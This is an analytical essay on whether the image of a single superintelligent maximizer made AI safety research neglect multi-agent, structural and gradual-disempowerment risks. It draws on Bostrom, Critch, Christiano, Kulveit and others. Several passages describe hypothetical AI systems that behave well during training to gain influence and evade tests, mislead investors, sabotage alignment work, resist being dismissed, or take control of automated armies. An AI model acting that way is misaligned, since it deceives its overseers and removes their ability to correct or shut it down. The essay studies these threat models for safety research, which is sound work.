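# Did the picture of a single superintelligent maximizer lead AI safety research to neglect risks from many agents and from social structure?

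## What exactly is the charge?

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field began in the 2000s with a handful of people, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked what would happen if someone built a machine far more intelligent than any human, and their work often described such a machine as one agent that pursues one goal as effectively as it can. The research problem became how to give that agent a goal people could accept.

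Critics say this picture led researchers to concentrate on a single system, so too few studied harm from many AIs interacting, malicious use, the delegation of decisions among many people and systems, or a slow loss of human influence without a takeover. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that safety research has mostly focused on individual systems because researchers assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) will arrive as a single system. They think general ability might appear first in groups of narrower agents that coordinate and pool their skills. Aligning each agent separately would then not remove all of the danger.

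The charge is that AI safety researchers paid little attention to risks from many agents and from social structure, that the picture of a single superintelligent maximizer drew their attention away from those risks, and that they should have paid more attention to them. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### The maximizer

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

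EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow road and certainly deliver the parcel on time (utility 6), or take a fast road and either deliver it early with probability 0.7 (utility 10) or lose it with probability 0.3 (utility 0). The fast road scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot takes it. Utilities can rank outcomes by parcels delivered, human happiness or paperclips, so they have no built-in moral content.

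The usual reason given for expecting a very capable AI to behave like this is a family of results known as coherence arguments. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these, a theorem that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that tiny changes in its probability outweigh everything else (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two options does not change which one the agent prefers (independence).

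An agent that breaks the conditions can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose it holds B, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can sell it A for B plus a cent, then C for A plus a cent, then B for C plus a cent, leaving it with B again and three cents poorer. A capable agent, or the people training it, would presumably get rid of losses like that. So the more capable the agent, the closer its behaviour should come to a maximizer's, whatever its inner workings. Theorists could therefore reason about what such a machine would do when nobody knew how to build one, which made the model attractive.

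The argument has gaps. The theorem guarantees that some function fits the agent's choices but doesn't limit how strange that function may be, and with enough ingenuity one can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing something. An agent with no preference between certain options violates completeness, yet it can escape the money trap by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. People in the field have also argued about what the model means. In a transcribed debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed as one topic what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions, though he rated it as probably secondary.

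If we accept the model anyway, it leads to a particular research problem. A maximizer gives up anything its utility function omits whenever doing so gains a little more of what the function counts, and greater ability lets it find more extreme trades. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after the machine is switched off, so a wide range of goals would lead it to resist its makers. If the agent is also much stronger than everyone else, the future depends on what its utility function contains, so the problem is to get that function right beforehand.

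The last step requires one agent to be much stronger than everyone else, which the coherence arguments do not establish. There can be many utility maximizers at once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in a book on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, and standard game theory treats every player as an expected utility maximizer.

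A small example shows what the single-agent version leaves out. Two fishing companies each let an AI agent set their catch. If both agents hold back, each company earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, its company earns 5 and the other earns 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent holds back. The expected payoff is 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* for overfishing and 3*q* for holding back. Overfishing pays more for every *q* from 0 to 1, so both agents overfish and each company earns 1 when it could have earned 3. Each agent has exactly the goal its owner intended, and the loss comes from the situation the two agents are in.

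Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm of this kind, from conflict, collusion or cascading failure among AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI models in strategic situations, takes its scenarios from games with two players and two moves each, like the one above, and matches them to entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. Its premise is that individually competent and well-intentioned agents can still produce disasters together. Human societies have treaties, contracts and regulators to limit such failures, but AI systems in similar positions mostly lack them. Researchers could therefore have used the mathematics of utility maximization to study many agents all along. If they used it mainly to study one, something other than the mathematics must explain why.

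### One power or many

The missing premise concerns how power is distributed once very capable AI exists. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton can contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

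The concept of a singleton is much broader than a single AI, though people often confuse the two. Bostrom valued the concept because every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. The main danger he named was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A researcher could expect a singleton in the long run and still expect many competing AIs for decades before then.

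A future is unipolar if one agent holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The most important route to a unipolar future in this debate is a fast local takeoff, a rapid jump in ability inside one AI project before rivals can catch up. That project, or its AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Someone who expects this has reason to worry mostly about the first system, and perhaps to plan for a pivotal act, a drastic early step that stops anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe.

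### Accidents, misuse and structure

Several of the supposedly neglected risks have little to do with the number of AIs. Most writers sort these risks with a scheme from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the website Lawfare. Misuse risks arise when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with deepfakes for political disruption, automated phishing, or drones used as flying bombs. Accident risks arise when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is a special case of accident, and the one the maximizer model makes vivid.

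Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one party who could have behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the causal chain is often much longer. On one well-known account, European railways helped bring on the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.) Structural risk is harm that arises in this way, through incentives, competition or institutions. A risk is structural if replacing one actor with a more careful or better-motivated one would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

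AI and social structure influence each other. AI can change the situation people face. For example, better processing of sensor data might let one state track another's missiles and submarines, so that the second state could no longer count on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even a defensively minded government would then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, whether or not any AI took part in the fighting. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly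 thinking of cutting the unit. Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list eight structural sources of risk, including competitive incentives, unclear responsibility and irreversible achievements. Andrew Critch's later scenario of a "production web" of automated companies also describes a structural risk.

The categories in this scheme overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, acknowledges the overlap, and also that the boundary is vague if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important. Some of the disagreement is about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame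 Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or organization was in the wrong. These unclear boundaries complicate any attempt to count neglected work, because two careful readers could put the same paper in different categories.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

A year after the Lawfare article, Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, connected these risks to pictures of what AI will be like. He then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked.

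In the superintelligence perspective, the central challenge is an AI agent with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. This perspective is most useful if takeoff is fast, and it implies focusing on AI safety and the few groups likely to build the first such system. The ecology perspective replaces that agent with a global population of AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe cited Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which copies of human minds running on computers displace biological humans from the economy, and Eric Drexler's forecast that many narrow AI services will do the work others expect of one general agent. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane versions could raise inequality, make surveillance cheaper, shift military power or weaken nuclear stability.

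The more weight someone gives to the second and third pictures, the more widely they will see risk spread over different scenarios, and the more they will think existing institutions matter to the outcome. Dafoe's example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, though it is hard to fault any one person or group for these. He wanted a broad portfolio that kept the superintelligence picture. He also argued that indirect factors can deserve as much effort as proximate ones, since discouraging smoking can do more against cancer than paying for chemotherapy.

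Some people combine the picture of a single superintelligence with concern about many agents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in several rounds, reproduces anonymous comments. One respondent wanted to prioritize a listed risk "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons" and in the same comment feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. Another worried less about a sudden takeoff of the first AGI than about many coordinated systems outpacing human oversight.

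### An early version of the complaint

"Utopia in the Fog", a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, argued that AI safety work had value but received too much attention compared with futures that no single agent controls. It described three scenarios: an economy of emulated human minds, evolutionary competition that gradually eliminates everything people care about, and arms races among enhanced or artificial agents. The essay called for research in game theory and in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested players produce good results.

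The evidence of neglect was thin. The author listed the research groups and individuals then working on reliable AI, found only three people who had researched multi-agent futures, and noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 Amazon reviews while Hanson's book had 30. The list was one person's impression, and Amazon reviews measure popular interest, not research effort.

One commenter, who worked on alignment, disputed the framing. The commenter did not think a single superintelligence was likely and expected a world full of superintelligent systems by default. Alignment research would matter just as much in that world, the commenter argued, because people who delegate to an AI want it to do what they intended, however many other AIs exist. The main difference would be that aligned systems had to compete closely with unaligned ones. The author answered that if no agent quickly gains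 a decisive advantage, developers can build many agents and weed out the bad ones, so much of the theory about getting the first one right is no longer urgent. But well-meaning groups, the author added, would still fight over security fears and shared resources. This exchange contains most of the later argument about whether the neglect was a mistake.

The essay blamed an "availability cascade", in which an idea spreads because it is simple and striking, and each convert makes it look more credible to the next. This explanation did not involve utility theory.

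### Four claims to test

The charge comes apart into four claims:

1. Work on multi-agent, misuse and structural risks, and on gradual loss of human influence, was scarce.
2. The maximizer model caused the scarcity.
3. Other causes do not explain the scarcity as well.
4. The scarcity was a mistake, given what people knew at the time.

Scarcity is the easiest to check, in principle by counting papers, researchers and money. Small shares for these topics over many years would support the claim. A sizeable literature under other names, such as governance, security or economics, would weaken it. The result depends heavily on who counts as part of the field, since Dafoe's work on structural risk came from inside the community that critics accuse. The answer may also differ by risk. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the split between misuse and accident as the prevailing approach and praised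 analysts for outlining both, which is evidence against a general neglect of misuse, at least among people working on policy.

The maximizer model caused the neglect only if it changed what people worked on. The best evidence would be researchers who set aside questions about many agents and gave the single maximizer as their reason, or who widened their agenda after abandoning the model. The evidence against would be people who held the model and still studied many agents, and people who never used it and ignored the same risks. Game theory uses the same maximizers, so critics also have to show that the model itself narrowed the research, rather than an expectation of fast local takeoff alone.

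That expectation is the leading rival cause. Researchers may also have judged that the single-agent case is simpler and has to come first, or that others would handle the rest, or they may have lacked the training. Dafoe suggested that people worried about extinction favour the superintelligence perspective because it offers novel, concrete and direct ways for humans to lose all power. Comparing AI safety researchers with outsiders would help separate these causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that social scientists, who had never organized their work around a superintelligent maximizer, had also been slow to pay attention to AI. The notable exceptions were mostly economists, who routinely use models of utility maximizers. This was only a passing remark, but it is some evidence against the maximizer model being the main cause. A gap that persisted after allowing for takeoff views, skills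 and funding would be evidence for it.

Whether the scarcity of this work was a mistake depends on what the work could have achieved. The critics' case is stronger if the warnings were public early and useful projects were feasible. It is weaker if nobody could have made progress before real systems existed, or if everything else depended on aligning one system first, as the commenter on "Utopia in the Fog" came close to saying. A disaster among AI agents in 2026 would not by itself show that a researcher in 2010 chose a topic badly.

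## Which risks is the field said to have overlooked?

Most people can picture a criminal misusing a capable AI, but the other risks on the critics' list are harder to picture because no single system or person would be responsible for the catastrophe. Research that aligns one system at a time leaves a real gap if such a catastrophe could happen even when every AI does what its owner wants. Otherwise, the focus on single systems looks much more sensible.

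### The production web

The best-known story of this kind comes from Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an online post for AI researchers. The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including some conflict resolution. Companies that keep human managers start to fall behind, so they automate too.

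Highly automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, and they begin to trade mostly with each other. Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, eventually supply one another with everything they need, forming a closed network called the production web. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous severance pay.

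Few people object, because the web sells them many goods cheaply. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer no remedy, since competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies, which no longer need to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

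Critch then retold the story with different actors, and every version ends with human extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries offer looser rules and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a fast version, automated trading organizations win the public over with free houses and cars. At the start of the second year, they are covering the land with factories that each build five more factories a day.

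Critch called the common element a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic if its outcome depends little on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the path, and the group still arrives. Sometimes it is easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person.

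In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compared it to a control loop, such as a thermostat regulating a room's temperature. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to faster rivals until it automates or shrinks. Realigning one AI or closing one company would leave the pressure in place. Critch therefore wanted researchers to give AI systems strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction, and to reduce the pressure by finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He counted a race among AI companies to cut safety standards as another such process, and he complained that few people thought in technical terms about both extinction and group behaviour.

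The production web is a story supported only by the plausibility of its steps. One reviewer, who had asked everyone they mentored to study the post, still questioned the assumption, behind nearly every step, that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. Such friction would delay the process but would stop it only if it lasted, and in Critch's versions a single permissive country is enough to restart the competition.

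His flash war applies the same idea to weapons. Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's arsenal, and each threatens to answer an attack with total destruction. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert human officers who have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Better detection would make this less likely, so the war is partly an accident. It is also a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a false alarm is fatal only where both sides rely on threats of annihilation and have no way to de-escalate.

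### Gradual disempowerment

In Critch's scenario, companies stop serving people once they no longer need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why institutions serve people at all, and extended the argument from markets to states and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues think companies, governments and cultures satisfy human preferences fairly well, for two reasons. People control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, which implicitly limits how badly they can treat people. Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies make things that workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Beliefs and customs need living people to pass them on, so a culture that ruins its followers tends to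 disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underrate this implicit limit because no one has seen the world without it.

The economy now runs mostly on human work and human demand. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Because these figures come from an economy that depends on people, predictions about one that doesn't have to rest on reasoning about incentives. Companies that keep humans in charge would lose to companies that delegate more to AI. Developers can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers, but have almost no comparable obligations for software. Once workers expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer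 of them train for it, which creates a shortage that AI then fills.

Taxes illustrate the argument. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital, and the government taxes both at 30%. (The numbers are invented, apart from labour's share.) It collects 18 from wages and 12 from capital. If mass emigration or a long strike halved total wages, the government would lose 9 of its 30, even before counting the damage to profits. It therefore has a strong reason to keep its workers educated, healthy and reasonably content.

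Now suppose that AI does most of the work, output triples to 300, and wages fall to 15. The government collects 4.5 from wages and 85.5 from capital, for a total of 90. Halving wages would now cost it 2.25, or 2.5% of its revenue. If it gives 60 of the 90 to citizens who live on wages, their income after tax and benefits rises from 42 to 70.5. But the government could stop paying that 60, and they would have almost nothing left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people turn to the state for protection from the economy just as the state stops relying on them.

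The link from revenue to accountability has some historical support. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives on outside income, such as oil money, more than on taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite such countries as cases where governments became more independent of their citizens. But Norway became a major oil exporter and stayed a democracy, so good institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue, at least while the state still needs its people for other things. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove those other needs too. Software could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew. No state has yet run on AI labour, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

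Losses in one domain can also spread to the others, and checks and balances help only if at least one institution still answers to people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich from replacing workers could do the same to weaken limits on AI. A state that tried to protect people from AI-made propaganda would have to decide what they may see, and would gain power over the opinions that are supposed to keep it in check.

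Kulveit and colleagues describe a small observed case involving culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile persona called Sydney. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data for later models. Other developers' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The case did little harm, and it shows only that AI systems can help keep a cultural pattern alive, not that such patterns would become harmful to people.

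Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but control less and less of what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying goods that people need to survive. The worse outcome also requires people to lose their purchasing power and political protection, and most of the later dispute is about whether that would happen.

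### Christiano's earlier version

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Six years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019), but he described what he expected if researchers failed at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. He thought the usual image of one malicious AI taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

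He expected the first problems to come from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to teach it to help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap by searching through enormous numbers of strategies. A police force that relies on it might reduce the number of reported crimes by hiding information and intimidating people who complain. Investors might watch their wealth rise on paper while their AI advisers mislead them about what that wealth achieves. People could fix each measure for a while, until the system became too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Many of them would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

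A more violent ending is possible if training also produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well during training because good behaviour earns it more influence, so tests for good behaviour could not reliably screen it out. Eventually a war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause many automated systems to fail together, when people could no longer run things without them. The influence-seeking systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

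In an interview on AI safety research (AXRP, 2021), Christiano described how people might become unable to reverse their decision to delegate work to AI. Once they had handed it to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have built a collective much more powerful than themselves. They would have nobody else to do the work, and the collective could stop them from dismissing it.

Like the commenter on "Utopia in the Fog", Christiano expected many powerful AIs and still worked on aligning each one with its users. He said the basic problem would be the same if AI progress were so fast that everything happened inside one laboratory.

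A commenter on Christiano's post worried that its wording made readers underestimate the violence. A journalist's summary had described a future in which people merely become irrelevant. The commenter argued that misaligned systems would control the automated armies by then, and could use them to take everything and kill anyone who resisted.

### The aligned-firm objection

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked why the shareholders in the production web do so badly. If every company's AI tries to benefit its owners, he argued, it will automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest heavily, as Critch says. But the owners also want food and air, so when farmland or oxygen runs short, the AI should try as hard to secure these as its rivals try to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive should also warn the board long before that. Competition can explain why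 companies produce so much, but Christiano thought it did not explain where the proceeds go.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly thought the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they no longer served the people who used them. She accepted that several AIs, each loyal to a different user, could still produce a result that is bad for every user, like the overfishing agents in the earlier example. But she thought the users could ask those AIs to design better ways to cooperate. On this view, solving alignment for single systems also solves much of the problem of many systems.

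Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically 0. In his version, the board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels more and more of them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a deal, partly because competition law discourages such agreements. Each company moves gradually away from what its owners want, through steps that they approved.

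Christiano replied that an AI which keeps him happy from day to day while drifting away from what he really wants is a clear case of misalignment. The arithmetic also holds only if nobody corrects small mistakes before they multiply into disaster. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard the corrections are. On this view, an AI that a small team can check in a couple of days is nearly aligned, and the main danger is the pressure to skip the check. If the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training, the AI was badly misaligned to begin with.

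Christiano also doubted that competition would penalize kindness enough to eliminate it. He imagined an economy in which people reinvest 99% of their income on average, while he reinvests 95% and spends the rest on things he cares about. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple calculation gives a smaller loss. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, his wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and his share falls by roughly a third. Keeping humans alive and comfortable would cost a tiny part of such an economy. The calculation assumes that property rights hold, and Christiano thought war and expropriation were much more plausible threats than being slowly outcompeted.

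Critch's strongest reply concerned the period before that growth. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency grows up inside one of them and makes it so productive that the other culture feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. Each subculture helps its own culture keep up, and together they squeeze out the values both cultures wanted to preserve. Christiano asked why people who cared about human welfare could not invest as shrewdly as people who did not. He also asked why the American and Chinese branches of an industry would help each other, when a company that gave its discoveries to foreign rivals would lose money. The thread did not settle either question.

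The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, so a handful of powers could force companies to slow down. Loyal superintelligent advisers would also warn leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. He expected governments to act more as they had on nuclear weapons than on climate change. Another commenter defended the flash war scenario by imagining AI systems that were loyal but bad at judging conflicts, and so sincerely advised their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand their weapons to systems that could not foresee the result. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see an AI do well elsewhere and wrongly trust it with war.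 This scenario does not require disloyal AI and seems to be the best counterexample in the thread, although it depends on leaders making a very bad decision about what to delegate.

Critch put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. By 2024, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to their extinction. These are personal judgements, and other people who considered the same story carefully reached very different ones. Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate for a newsletter, said the story depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, so making either much less serious would make it implausible. Critch agreed, but they differed on where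 one more researcher would help most. Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to make AI obey its owners, so he wanted that researcher to work on bargaining and coordination. Shah and Christiano still leaned towards alignment.

### Does disempowerment need misaligned AI?

The same objection returned after the 2025 paper. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, concludes that the convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. In the tax example, AI-run businesses earn a capital income of 285, but that income belongs to somebody. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Because most people own little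 capital, the result could be an extremely unequal society, though somebody would still be in charge of it.

The critic made a similar point about states. Perhaps a few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies, few enough to negotiate with each other. With truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. The critic also argued that as long as people had the money, they would remain the main audience for culture and could refuse to pay for anything that harmed them. The critic guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment had been solved was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Some participants in a related discussion added that the paper's remedies would do little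 against threats such as coups or biological weapons.

Defenders answered that the critics' definition of "aligned" was too demanding. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous, then whole populations could lose influence even if every system were aligned. The critics would be right if "aligned" meant carrying out humanity's considered wishes, but few alignment projects aim for that. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also thinks disempowerment would happen even if developers aligned AI to each user and developer, because people would voluntarily hand over power in a vicious cycle. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Wiblin in an interview that ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if your own AI were perfectly loyal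 to you.

Capital may protect its owners less than the critics suppose. One defender questioned whether people could buy a share of an economy going through radical technological change, as investors now do with index funds. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth held before an economic transformation does not guarantee influence after it. But the entrepreneurs were also human, and the aristocrats did not starve, so the example fits the milder outcome much better than extinction. Defenders also disputed that informed leaders would coordinate. They noted that AI companies press ahead while acknowledging grave risks, and say that somebody else would do it otherwise. This evidence, at least, comes from actual behaviour, though the companies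 have not yet faced a danger as certain and immediate as the one the critic's few dozen leaders would face.

The notes then give a stronger version of the thesis, which their author found more persuasive than expected. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Many customers like an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell more of that kind. People who insist on truthful AI tend to use less AI and found fewer AI companies, so they lose influence. Others adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as the idea that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as human ones. All this can happen without any AI seizing power or any small group planning to, as long as the systems are slightly unfaithful to the people who use them.

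The critic doubted that such slight unfaithfulness could last. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and in that time developers would set millions of very fast AI systems to work on alignment. Alignment would keep improving if those systems were faithful enough to help. Otherwise they might sabotage the work, and the danger would again be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. The critic admitted that the systems might instead settle into chasing local rewards without helping or hindering the research.

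Because the change would be slow, the critic suggested leaving most of this work until later, when people would understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the remedies would be much harder to adopt by then. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may become poorer and weaker than one that does not, so they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps and to need international coordination. Waiting would also require somebody to notice the change in time. Their paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. It reports no values for these measures.

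## What did the early books and papers say about worlds with many AIs?

Long before Critch described the production web, people were writing about economies run by machines for machines and about competition that erodes what people value. Critics now blame some of these same writers for the focus on a single system.

### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom's paper on the singleton appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006 and grew out of remarks he published in 2002. Much of it is about the dangers of a world without a singleton. Besides arms races, Bostrom listed three problems that many independent powers might never solve. They might race to colonize space and burn up its resources, as the economist Robin Hanson had predicted from a model. One state or small group might get superintelligence first and take an enormous share of the world's resources. Or evolution among competing populations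 might have terrible results, since there is no firm reason to expect it to favor good outcomes. A singleton could change which traits help a population spread.

He also described protections that a singleton would lack. In a divided world, if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals can overtake it, some of its people can leave, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. He warned that trying to create a singleton by force would also be dangerous while others still have significant power.

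Someone who fears competition among many powers has a reason to want one power strong enough to end it. The urgent question is then whether that power will be good and, if it is a machine, how to align it. So concern about many agents can lead to research on one agent, even without the maximizer model.

### What *Superintelligence* covered

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of months might be enough, according to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's chapter-by-chapter summary. Bostrom thought the answer depended mostly on the speed of takeoff. Two projects would rarely be going through takeoff at the same time if it took days or weeks, but several might be if it took decades.

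Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about multipolar futures. Katja Grace summarized its first part in *Superintelligence 17* (2015), for an online reading group she ran. Bostrom noted that predicting such a world also requires analyzing how the agents interact. He then assumed cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid change, light regulation and secure property rights. Under those conditions, no employer pays a person much more than the substitute costs. To use an invented figure, if software that does the same work costs 50 cents an hour to run, wages fall to about 50 cents an hour, which may not buy enough food. There might be exceptions, since some customers pay more for handmade goods.

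Bostrom compared human workers with horses. In a passage that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he wrote that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and that owners sold many of the unwanted animals to meatpackers. In his scenario, capital would earn all the income, and people who owned none would depend on charity or redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues started from the same shift in income eleven years later.

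Redistribution has its own problem if the recipients can copy themselves. Suppose a common fund can support 1,000 programs, and each program copies itself once a month. Starting from a single program, the population reaches 1,024 after ten months, and from then on each new copy makes everyone poorer. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need 250 years to grow as much. Bostrom's remedy was to make parents pay for their offspring out of their own resources. One participant in the reading group saw a similar difficulty for democracy. Most people think that everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. All three rules would be hard to keep if digital minds could spend money to multiply quickly.

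Grace also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to keep complementing human labour. He thinks people who work well with machines will become extremely rich and employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants. Grace agreed that automation has raised wages overall so far, but she found it hard to imagine a person earning more than the cost of a machine that can do everything the person can.

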